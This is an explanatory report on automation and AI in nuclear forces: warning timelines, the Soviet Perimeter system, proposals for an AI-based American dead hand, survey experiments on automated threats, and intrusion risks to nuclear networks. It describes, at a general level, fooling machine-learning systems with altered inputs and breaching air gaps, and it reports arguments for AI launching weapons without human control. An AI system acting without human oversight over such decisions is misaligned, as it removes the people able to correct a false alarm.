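# Digital, physical and political security risks of automated nuclear forces

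## What is an automated nuclear force system, and what can go wrong with it?

A nuclear force includes warheads, missiles, and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 is the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. An automated nuclear force system is any part of this force, from warning sensor to delivery vehicle, that performs its function without a person acting at that step. The term includes systems that do not decide on nuclear war, such as a satellite that detects the heat of a rocket motor and relays the reading to the ground, or a missile that steers itself after launch.

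American NC3 comprises more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to an estimate in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). Most serve both conventional and nuclear missions, an overlap specialists call entanglement. Much of the detail is secret. Public knowledge comes from official handbooks, accounts by former commanders and outside reconstructions, and most of it concerns the United States.

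### From warning to delivery

Nuclear operations run through warning, assessment, decision, order and delivery. Early warning means detecting and assessing a possible missile attack using satellite and radar data. According to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), American infrared satellites detect the plume of a large rocket almost immediately, and radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts detect the missile later, in mid-flight. The two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles, so a fault that causes a false reading in one should not affect the other.

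Assessment falls to teams at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, and at Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces. They report how confident they are that an attack is under way. If confidence is high enough, the president joins an emergency conference and hears a set of prepared strike options. Only the president can order a launch, and no adviser's consent is necessary. (India and Pakistan place the decision under councils that their prime ministers lead.)

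The president then proves his identity with a code, and the command centre in the Pentagon turns the decision into an encrypted message of reportedly about 150 characters. Missile, submarine and bomber crews check the message against codes in their own safes, unlock the weapons and launch. Nobody can recall or disarm a ballistic missile after launch.

American doctrine instead divides the same work into five functions, which Shanahan (2025) lists in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* as force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Force management and planning go on constantly in peacetime, which is why a president has options to choose from in a crisis.

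### The minutes available

A long-range missile from Russian territory reaches the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). Detection, assessment, communication and launch must all happen within that time if the president is to respond before the warheads land. Analysts cited in the primer estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. Knight-Boyle gives the same figure, but she takes it from the Congressional Research Service and several other timings from the late Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, so the agreement in this literature is weaker confirmation than it appears.

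Missile flight times are even shorter in some other places. The Independent put the flight from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad to London at about six minutes. However, Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines, and the survival of a submarine at sea does not depend on a response within six minutes.

Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike on sensor evidence, before any incoming warhead has exploded. The Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons' *Terminology* rightly objects that speakers use the phrase in several senses. The United States wanted this option so that it could respond before an attack destroyed most of its forces, their command system and even the president (Winnefeld, 2019). Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the option entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

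Whether it is also a policy is disputed. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) traces the dispute through the post-Cold War debate. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, defenders of the current posture point out that nothing requires a president to launch. Critics answer that the procedure itself puts pressure on the president to launch. Blair (2007) described the decision process as "quasi-automatic" and as "going to war by checklist", although people carry out every step.

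Both sides can be right, because time pressure varies across the force. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair's (2019) minute-by-minute reconstruction of the American timeline, the first Russian warheads explode 27 to 30 minutes after launch, while American submarines begin firing only at 35 to 40 minutes. The submarines provide a second-strike capability, meaning they can retaliate after a nuclear attack. Acting quickly protects the missiles in silos, the bombers on the ground and the command system, all of which the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes as acutely vulnerable. The need for speed is also the main argument for automating any step in the chain, since a machine can save some of the time people take.

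### Degrees of automation

In a 2019 primer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin sets out a common way of grading machines as automatic, automated or autonomous. An automatic system responds mechanically to an input and follows a fixed procedure with no allowance for surprises. An automated system copes with some variation but follows prescriptive rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. An autonomous system composes courses of action and selects among them. Experts disagree about where the boundaries lie, and real systems straddle them, so it is safer to treat autonomy, the ability of a system to choose its actions in a changing environment without human direction, as a matter of degree and of function. Warning software that raises an alert when a heat signature passes a preset threshold has little autonomy, while an uncrewed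 submarine that picks its own route across an ocean has much more.

In a rule-based system, programmers write the rules that determine its behaviour, and other programmers can read them. A machine learning system's behaviour is instead built from data. Engineers can observe its inputs and outputs but have great difficulty following the computation between them, so they cannot say with confidence how it will respond to an input unlike its training examples. SIPRI's primer cites one experiment in which changes to an image too slight for the human eye to see made a recognition system mislabel it completely, and another in which researchers produced images that were meaningless to people but that software identified as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence.

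No country has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to train a nuclear warning system on tests, simulations and peacetime readings, with no real examples of the attack it would be most important to detect.

The last distinction is how much human oversight a system has. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody oversees the action directly. These labels apply to functions, not whole weapons. For example, humans are in the loop for the launch of an American land-based missile, because crews must turn their keys, but they are out of the loop after that.

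### Always and never

Governments demand that nuclear weapons always work when properly ordered and never be used otherwise. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, says these demands require military commands to do the impossible. He credits the phrase "always/never dilemma" to his colleague Peter Feaver. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, notes that every state gives something up when it raises the readiness of its forces. Each lock, code and second signature makes an unauthorised launch less likely but can also delay or block a proper order.

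The launch rules for American land-based missiles are meant to prevent unauthorized launches while ensuring that ordered launches happen. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys together, so one person can't act alone. Only two crews need to "vote" to launch, so a few dead, absent or unwilling officers can't block the order. Knight-Boyle points out that six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch.

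When time is short, leaders have sometimes leaned towards "always" by giving subordinates permission in advance. A chapter on such pre-delegation in a Carnegie Endowment volume on cyber conflict describes the discomfort of authorising an action without knowing exactly when and how a subordinate will use the authority. Arceneaux argues that delegating early in a crisis endangers stability. An automated step resembles pre-delegation to a rule that somebody wrote years earlier. It runs even where a human operator would hesitate or desert, and it processes a wrong input in the same way as a correct one. It may also keep working after its operators have died. The Soviet Perimeter system, meant to secure retaliation even with the leadership dead, took this furthest.

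However, the always/never requirement does not prevent a mistaken launch. If a president orders a launch because of a false alarm, the order is proper and the weapons work. Both halves of the requirement are met, but the result is an unprovoked nuclear attack.

### Three kinds of risk

A list of what can go wrong must therefore include more than unauthorised and failed launches. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) is a useful starting point because it sorts threats from the deliberate misuse of AI into three domains. Digital security covers automated hacking, along with attacks on AI systems through doctored inputs or training data. Physical security covers attacks by drones and other machines, and the subversion of vehicles. Political security covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and fabricated video.

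Applied to nuclear forces, the labels keep their names and change some of their contents:

- **Digital risk** is intrusion into the computers and data of an automated nuclear force system.
- **Physical risk** is tampering with its hardware, sites and vehicles.
- **Political risk** is the consequences of an automated false alarm or a misread signal, such as a leader's mistaken belief, a rival's alarmed response or a launch.

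Propaganda and faked video still count, but only where they feed an error of that sort.

The other change is to count accidents as well as attacks. Brundage and colleagues considered only cases in which somebody means harm. They excluded conflicts that spiral because autonomous weapons act ever faster, though they called such threats real and urgent. For nuclear forces, that exclusion would leave out much of the subject. An officer looking at a warning display has the same few minutes to judge a reading whether an intruder, a broken component or sunlight on a cloud caused it.

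Digital and physical risks are defined by where a failure starts, while political risks are defined by how people and governments interpret events. A political failure can begin even when every machine is working correctly. For example, a sensor may correctly detect a research rocket, but an officer may mistake the flight for an attack.

### The trusted computing base

Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, use a concept from computer security, the trusted computing base, to identify which machines have to work correctly for all this to hold. A computer system's trusted computing base is the full set of protection mechanisms that enforce its security policy. The policy should hold even if everything outside the base fails, but is no longer guaranteed if something inside it does.

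Nuclear deterrence also has a security policy, on their account. Authorised people must always be able to detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response and to launch that response, and unauthorised people must never be able to launch. The trusted computing base of deterrence therefore includes at least every system whose malfunction or compromise would break one of these conditions, including intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance systems as well as NC3.

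Avin and Amadae look for the danger mainly in the peripheral systems of this base. States protect the core systems heavily and hesitate to add autonomy or machine learning to them. Satellites that relay images, simulators that planners use to test strategies, and networks that bring news to officials get less scrutiny and are more likely to receive new software. Each addition enlarges the attack surface, which is the set of points where an outsider can reach or influence a system. Entanglement between conventional and nuclear systems adds to the risk, because an attacker may strike what looks like a conventional satellite or logistics network while the victim sees an assault on its nuclear forces.

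They concede that it is hard to chart a path from one compromised peripheral system to an unauthorised launch, which suggests splitting their claim by condition. For the "never unauthorised" condition, the launch chain with its codes and keys matters more than a news feed or a simulator, since corrupting either would not forge a launch order. For the detection condition, peripheral systems matter a great deal, because a leader can give a fully authorised order based on false information. But including these systems in the trusted computing base makes it very hard to secure. Security engineers prefer a base small enough to check, and one that includes the news is too large for that.

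Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, later reached a similar view. In 2025 he found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3, but he thought AI would almost certainly enter neighbouring systems, and he warned that leaders might not know it had shaped what they were told. This is an experienced insider's forecast and does not document any case.

### One reading, from satellite to silo

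In a hypothetical case, a satellite detects a bright infrared source over northern Russia. It may be a missile, a harmless rocket, a sensor fault or false data. The times below come from Blair's reconstruction, which is one expert's unofficial account. The points where risk enters are inferences from the sequence.

| Minutes after apparent launch | What happens | Where a person stands | Where risk enters |
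|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The satellite detects heat and transmits the data | Nobody acts | Digital: false or altered data. Physical: a damaged or blinded sensor |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence | Officers judge what the machines present | Political: a misread signal |
| 4–10 | The president joins the conference and hears the options | Commanders brief and the president listens | Political: an error gains authority as it rises |
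| 10–15 | Radars detect missiles in flight, or do not | Officers compare radar with satellite data | Digital and physical: a corrupted or disabled second source |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | The president, with any advisers who are on the line | Political: a decision on a false picture |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and the Pentagon transmits it | The president and command-centre staff | Digital: a blocked, altered or false message |
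| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles | Launch officers | Physical: tampering at the site |
| 22–27 | Missiles leave their silos | Nobody can intervene | A fault in flight is beyond correction |

The sources disagree about whether one kind of sensor is enough to trigger a warning. Saltini and colleagues write that an American alert requires detection by at least two independent kinds of sensor. In Blair's timeline, the president may hear of the threat four to nine minutes after launch, before any ground radar could have detected the missile. Knight-Boyle adds that a president might decide to launch without waiting for the radars. The accounts may refer to different thresholds, one for a formal alert and one for a telephone call. If Blair is right, one corrupted stream of satellite data could be enough to send the president a false warning.

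If the alarm is false, the radars offer the best chance of exposing it, because they should detect nothing. But on Blair's figures, a president who waits for the whole radar window has about two minutes left to deliberate. A missile from a nearby submarine would not leave enough time for the full sequence, since a 15-minute flight would end before the Pentagon had begun to send the order. Some step would have to be shortened, and deliberation is the easiest to shorten.

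Accidents can also happen at the order stage without an intruder. Blair wrote that he personally knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Launch crews, the last people in the sequence, can check whether an order is authentic but not whether the satellite data behind it were correct.

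## Which nuclear functions already run without a person, and why?

Engineers began automating nuclear forces decades ago, mostly for routine work such as relaying orders and loading target data into missiles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union went much further with Perimeter, a system that could set a retaliatory strike in motion after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand, and Russian officials say it still works.

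### Perimeter, step by step

Most of the public detail comes from two accounts. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, used interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key points. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, used interviews that former Soviet officers gave in the early 1990s, along with later journalism and Blair's own article. Put together, they give this sequence:

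1. In a crisis, the General Staff (the highest Soviet military body) activates the system. It sends a radio bunker outside Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Sensors monitor Soviet territory for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion.
3. If they register an explosion, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff.
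4. If it cannot, and no order to halt arrives within a set period (somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour), launch authority passes to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. Command rockets take off and spend about 30 minutes in flight, broadcasting launch orders to missiles across the country.

On 13 November 1984 the Soviet Union tested the last part of this chain. According to Blair, a simulated war room in Leningrad activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and one of them launched toward a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and they looked like an ordinary test. Blair's account of the link between them is based on interviews. If his informants were right, the exercise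 showed that the relay worked, but nothing in his account suggests that it tested whether the sensors could tell a nuclear attack from something else.

Three conditions protect against a mistaken launch: the system must be switched on, it must detect a nuclear explosion, and the General Staff must be silent. One faulty sensor or broken cable should therefore not be enough to cause a launch. But a single nuclear explosion near Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, could meet the second condition and also silence the General Staff. The only remaining protection would be that the General Staff had left the system off, and in a crisis it would have switched it on. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis.

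### How automatic was it?

The accounts disagree about what the officers in the bunker were there to do. In Blair's version a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest is "totally automated": the command rockets fire themselves, and the combat missiles respond without their crews. Horowitz and colleagues write that a human stays in the loop for the final decision to launch. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes a system that orders a launch automatically or semi-automatically "depending on the setting", which would reconcile the two. (Beudot also puts three duty officers under the Ural Mountains, while Blair's radio bunker is 40 miles south of Moscow. Either the system had more than one site or somebody is mistaken.)

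In interviews that Horowitz and colleagues cite, former Soviet officials Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov said that the Soviet Union had studied a dead hand, and perhaps developed it, but never deployed it. They may have meant only a fully automatic version. Two other former officials, Vitalii Kataev and Varfolomei Korobushin, confirmed that a system was active but were ambiguous about how much of it ran by itself.

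Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from a small group of retired officers and engineers, speaking years later about a secret system. The number of publications makes the evidence look broader than it is, because several of them, including IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, retell one 2009 Wired article by Nicholas Thompson. One of Thompson's main sources was Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel.

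A semi-automatic system with people at the last step seems most likely. The officers would know only that instruments had registered a nuclear explosion and that Moscow had stopped answering, so they would have the same information as the machine and nobody to consult. An officer could still refuse or freeze, but would add little independent judgement about whether an attack had really happened.

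Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, report that senior Russian officials called the system "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018. Neither description shows how much of it is automatic today. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia kept it on combat alert at all times, which seems to conflict with the view that leaders activate it only in a crisis. Both can be true if "alert" meant that the equipment was ready to be activated.

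### A deterrent that nobody announced

The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a character objects that a secret machine cannot deter an enemy.

In the passages of Thompson's article that WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reproduces, the Soviet informants Yarynich and Zheleznyakov explain that Perimeter's designers wanted to restrain their own side. A leader who sees an ambiguous warning may launch at once for fear of losing the chance. If he knows that retaliation will follow even after his death, he can wait to see whether the warning is real. Yarynich also told Thompson that the system took sole responsibility away from senior politicians and officers.

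The argument is sound within its limits and consistent with Perimeter's secrecy. However, it comes from people who had worked on such systems and had reason to present them as stabilising, and no public evidence shows that a Soviet leader ever waited longer because Perimeter existed. According to Depp and Scharre, such a system also makes it easier for an accident to lead to catastrophe.

The United States dealt with the same fear by delegating authority to people. Blair called its arrangements an American version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry". From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, he wrote, some American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter checks nearly the same conditions. But unlike an automated sequence, which tests only the conditions its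 designers thought of, a general who lost contact with Washington could look for other explanations.

### Older automation in both arsenals

Perimeter is the extreme case. The table lists other automated functions that Horowitz and colleagues describe. Their account draws partly on Blair's work and partly on press and government reports.

| Function | What runs by itself | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
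| Early warning, United States and Russia | Software turns sensor readings into alerts | Officers judge the alerts |
| Sending orders, United States | A network in service from 1968 could transmit a launch message even if an attack then destroyed the command centres | An operator had to activate the network and start the message |
| Sending orders, Soviet Union | An automated broadcast network delivered battle orders | Commanders issued the orders |
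| Setting targets, United States and Russia | Computers could reportedly retarget the whole missile force in ten seconds | Leaders ordered the change |
| Launch without a flight plan, Russia | A missile reportedly reverted to its wartime target | Nothing, once the missile had left |

Only the last row of the right-hand column gives a machine a decision about nuclear war. Yet even a modest rule can have large effects. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, and the ability to restore the old targets within seconds probably made this easier to accept. But Russian missiles reverted to their wartime targets by default, so one launched by accident would still have flown to the United States.

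Governments have had decades to learn how these rule-based systems behave, and the same kind of automation flies airliners and helps run nuclear power plants. It works well in predictable settings but often badly in unfamiliar ones.

### Artificial intelligence in nuclear forces today

When officials now discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear forces, they mostly mean machine learning, and the public record on it is much thinner. The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), a press report on the SIPRI Yearbook 2026, reports that nuclear-armed states are believed to use AI for support functions such as maintenance and monitoring, but not for launch or targeting decisions. The article also says that uncertainty about AI in nuclear command is growing. SIPRI's own press release on the Yearbook does not mention AI in command systems. Because these programmes are secret, the reported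 belief is a judgement rather than an established fact.

Somewhat more evidence is available for the United States. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp, both analysts at a Washington think tank when they wrote their 2024 article, told War on the Rocks that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense, which was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said some nuclear work continued, such as AI for the cybersecurity of NC3.

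Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, called the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation from March 2026. He wants AI throughout NC3, above all in early warning and detection, but not in the decision to use a weapon. He draws the line in roughly the same place as the two analysts who see little nuclear AI. Since 2022, official American policy has required a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use.

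Russia has Perimeter and is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. In 2014 it opened a National Defence Control Centre in Moscow, which combines information for conventional and nuclear operations. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Russia was investing heavily in AI, partly to analyse the data reaching this centre and other agencies. This is evidence that Russia wants to use AI for analysis, but not that it uses AI in launch decisions.

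**China** was investing in AI for decision support, according to the same source. Chinese officials worried that their warning systems would miss a sudden disarming strike, whereas American officials worried more about false alarms. A country with China's priority may prefer a sensitive system to a cautious one. In November 2024, China and the United States made matching public statements that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the statements an agreement, though they showed the same intent. He added that each military closely guards how it integrates AI.

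Britain and France have also stated that humans will keep control. Evidence on the remaining nuclear states is even weaker. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the forces' command system, but this may describe a standing order to soldiers rather than an automated system. Researchers at SIPRI find little clarity about national positions, or even about what governments mean by "human in the loop" and "human control".

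How a state stores its weapons also limits what it can automate. If it keeps warheads apart from missiles, somebody has to bring them together before any launch, whatever the software does. Observers have long assumed that India stores its warheads separately in peacetime. However, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), China and India may now occasionally deploy a few warheads on missiles in peacetime. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Putting more warheads on missiles would remove a physical obstacle to automation, though it would not in itself mean more automation.

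The line between supporting a decision and making one is also less clear than the official statements suggest. Depp and Scharre ask whether American policy would let an official hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack. A human would be in the loop, but might understand none of the data behind the recommendation. The label that software gives an event can also influence the decision. If software detects a crew fuelling a missile, it could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch", and an analyst would probably react differently to each.

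The Soviet Union had such a support system during the Cold War. The KGB, its intelligence service, built a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of power with the United States so that leaders would know when they needed to strike first. The program could not launch weapons, but its calculations reflected the leaders' existing fears because intelligence officers tended to supply data that matched them. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that many of these leaders may have found numbers especially convincing because they were trained engineers.

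### Why states automate

The best explanation for Perimeter is that the Soviet Union feared losing its leadership in a first strike. Horowitz and colleagues generalize from this case, hypothesizing that the less a state trusts its second-strike capability, the more risk it will accept from automation. A state whose forces would survive an attack gains little from a faster or more automatic response. The hypothesis is plausible, but its main support is the Soviet case that inspired it. It also depends on how secure leaders feel, which outsiders may misjudge.

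Automation is meant to relieve the pressure of short decision times in two ways. It can speed up warning, targeting and transmission, so that a president, who still decides whether to retaliate, has more of the available minutes to think. It can also guarantee retaliation, so that leaders do not have to decide within those minutes, which was the stated purpose of Perimeter. In that case, leaders make most of the decision in advance, when they activate the system.

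Another reason to automate is that satellites and intelligence services collect more data than analysts can examine. Software can search this data for unusual activity. Better detection could reassure a government that no attack is coming and make a surprise attack harder to carry out. But detecting unusual activity does not establish hostile intent. Horowitz and colleagues note that a country preparing a first strike may look much like one preparing to respond to a strike it fears.

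Some governments may also distrust their own officers. A regime that fears a coup could automate its nuclear forces so that only a few trusted people control them. Perimeter only partly fits this motive. In Blair's account, it bypassed the missile crews, who might have hesitated or disobeyed, but in the other accounts it gave enormous authority to a few relatively junior officers.

Automation also meets resistance, because leaders rarely want to give up control over their most important decision and people often distrust machines even when the machines do better. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people preferred human forecasters even after watching an algorithm outperform them, and lost confidence faster in an algorithm that erred than in a person who did. This reluctance may be healthy in nuclear forces, and it helps explain why no state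 is publicly known to have built a fully automatic launch system.

### The case for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need to build a dead hand of its own. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out Lowther and McGiffin's reasoning. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones shorten the time a president has to respond to a first strike, so an attack might cripple NC3 before anyone could order retaliation. If an enemy believed this, deterrence would weaken. Lowther and McGiffin proposed "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" to make retaliation certain even if the attack arrived too fast for people to act.

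Depp and Scharre accept that new weapons create a problem but reject a dead hand as the remedy. They would strengthen the American second-strike capability instead of "gambling humanity's future on an algorithm". They think current American policy already appears to prohibit a dead hand, and want the government to say so explicitly.

Submarines only partly answer Lowther and McGiffin's argument. Those at sea would probably survive a first strike, but their crews would still need a valid order, and the danger is that nobody would be left to send one. The chain of command therefore needs protection as well as the weapons. Horowitz and colleagues suggest some ways to protect it, such as long-endurance uncrewed aircraft that could replace lost communications satellites, and networks that repair themselves after an attack. These measures use automation to carry a human order, so an error in them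 would be much less dangerous than an error in a system that issues orders. Leaders could also delegate authority in advance to commanders who survive, but this has dangers of its own.

Much also depends on what would trigger the American system. By the usual account, Perimeter waited until it had detected nuclear explosions and then lost contact with commanders. Concern about shrinking warning time favours a system that acts sooner, on sensor evidence alone. Such a system would launch on warning, with no president to question whether the warning was real. A system that waited for explosions would be safer, but it would not save the missiles in their silos. It would guarantee only that the surviving weapons received an order, which sturdier communications could also do.

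The technology is also a weak point. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues judged machine learning too immature to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control, because altered inputs could fool it and it could learn in unexpected ways. AI has improved greatly since then, but better algorithms do not make up for the lack of data on real nuclear attacks. Even fairly optimistic writers do not go as far as Lowther and McGiffin. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, quoted by Schwartz and Horowitz, see benefits in AI for many nuclear tasks but still insist on a human in the loop for any use of the weapons.

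### Would an automated threat frighten anyone?

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation for defence, while Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a state could use it for coercion, which means using threats to make another state do something or refrain from it. Nuclear threats for aggressive ends are hard to believe, because carrying one out against a nuclear-armed opponent would invite retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then knows that only they can prevent a crash. An automated launch system might make a nuclear threat believable in the same way, because a computer will carry out even a ruinous threat unless somebody programs it to weigh the consequences.

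Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. In the scenario, set in 2030, Vladimir Putin still led Russia, which had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Participants first read a vague warning in which Putin told NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, without threatening nuclear use. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In the human-controlled version, the order went to the Russian military in the normal way. In the automated version, AI would launch the weapon as soon as Russian warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

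After each version, respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also said whether Britain should still join in using missiles or strike aircraft, which measured the threat's effectiveness. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of parliament, October 2024 |
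|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Explicit threats each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Was the automated threat more credible? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes, by over 13 points | No clear difference: 39.1% against 38.5% |
| Were people more willing to back down? | Yes: 20% against 10.9% strongly opposed crossing the line | No statistically significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
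| Did people think an accident more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No statistically significant difference |

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives the figure of over 13 points for credibility and refers to a sample of over 1,000 citizens, which matches the February 2024 survey. Schwartz and Horowitz intended that survey as a harder test, so they removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The credibility effect remained with the milder wording, but the effect on willingness to back down became too uncertain to count as a finding.

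The members of parliament were more willing to give way to the automated threat, even though they did not, on average, think it made a nuclear strike more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The members may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. The surveys did not test either explanation. The result could also be due to chance. The difference was nine percentage points, or about ten people in a sample of 117, although it was statistically significant.

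Making the threat explicit also affected these politicians more than automating it did. On a seven-point scale of opposition to crossing Putin's line, an explicit, human-controlled threat raised the average by 0.39 points over the vague warning. Automating the threat added another 0.18. A leader who wanted to intimidate the British parliament could therefore get most of the effect from an explicit threat without automating it.

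Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. In the 2023 survey, members of the public given an explicit threat saw Russia as more dangerous, were more in favour of higher military spending and opposed nuclear disarmament more strongly than those given the vague warning. Automating the threat did not significantly strengthen any of these reactions. Schwartz and Horowitz suspect that opinions had already moved about as far as they could.

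### Bluffing

In the scenario given to respondents, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and that the automated system was on. In a real crisis, NATO governments would have to establish this themselves, which would be their hardest problem. Software is hard to display, and no state would share a launch system's code with an enemy who might find a weakness in it. Horowitz and colleagues compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who pulls the steering wheel loose but cannot get it through the window, so the other driver does not know that the car is out of control.

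A government could therefore claim to have automated its weapons while actually keeping them under human control. If the claim worked, the government would gain the leverage without the risk of malfunction. But other governments can follow the same reasoning, so they have reason to doubt every such claim, including true ones. Schwartz and Horowitz list circumstances that might make a claim more believable: recent advances in AI, a leader who is losing a war, a regime known to distrust its army, or intelligence from spies and intercepted messages. They also argue that a threat can work without full belief, because even a modest chance that the system is real may make a government hesitate. The responses from members of parliament give this some support, since they made concessions without finding the automated threat more likely to end in a strike. But they had read that the system was on,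 so their answers cannot show how they would treat a claim they suspected was false.

Surveys of this kind have other limits. Respondents answered alone, with no allies to consult and no consequences to bear. They considered only one crisis, one adversary and one threatened country. Members of parliament do not command British forces, and a prime minister with intelligence briefings might react quite differently. The members read both versions, so they could have guessed what the researchers were comparing, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite earlier research in which this made little difference. They call the effects "meaningful but modest", and most respondents did not change their minds.

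The experiments are better evidence that a leader might be tempted to automate a nuclear threat than that it would work. Even then, the leader would be more tempted to claim to have an automated system than to build one. This makes it hard to judge Russia's assurances that Perimeter is ready and improved, because Moscow would have reason to give them whether or not the system worked.

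## Can an intruder reach the computers and networks of a nuclear force?

Intruders have entered military and industrial networks that serve the American nuclear force. There is no public evidence that anyone has broken into the launch chain itself and taken control of a weapon. This is limited reassurance, because victims often fail to notice intrusions and governments rarely discuss those in their nuclear systems.

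States have a motive to break into a rival's nuclear force. In peacetime they want to know how it works, and in a war they may want to stop it from firing. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) describes several precedents. A Cold War American programme called Canopy Wing combined electronic warfare with information operations to degrade Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Stuxnet, malicious software that Lindsay attributes to the United States and Israel, sabotaged machinery at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The United States may also have manipulated data inside North Korean missile systems. These cases show that states will attack nuclear programmes through computers, but the attacker did not demonstrably gain control of another country's nuclear weapons in any of them.

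### What an intruder could do

An intruder might spy on a nuclear force, block a warning or an order, feed it false information, or forge an order. The harm depends partly on whether a person checks the step the intruder reached.

Spying is the best documented of these. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a study by outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, describes "staggering losses" of weapon design information from the Department of Defense and its contractors. The losses were not specific to nuclear weapons. According to the board, the thieves also learned how American forces use their systems, including which processes are automated and which are controlled by people. Such knowledge is especially useful against an automated step, because an intruder who has copied a fixed rule can work out in advance how it will respond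 to an odd message, whereas two officers may react to the same message differently.

The main defence against spying is an air gap, which physically separates a computer from every outside network. An intruder then has to reach the machine or find somebody who will carry something to it, perhaps unwittingly. In 2008 somebody plugged in an infected flash drive and compromised classified American military networks. Air gaps are also hard to combine with autonomy. Avoiding unnecessary inputs is good security practice, but as Avin and Amadae point out, complex autonomous behaviour depends on many inputs, some of them from networks. Isolating such a system may therefore stop it from working.

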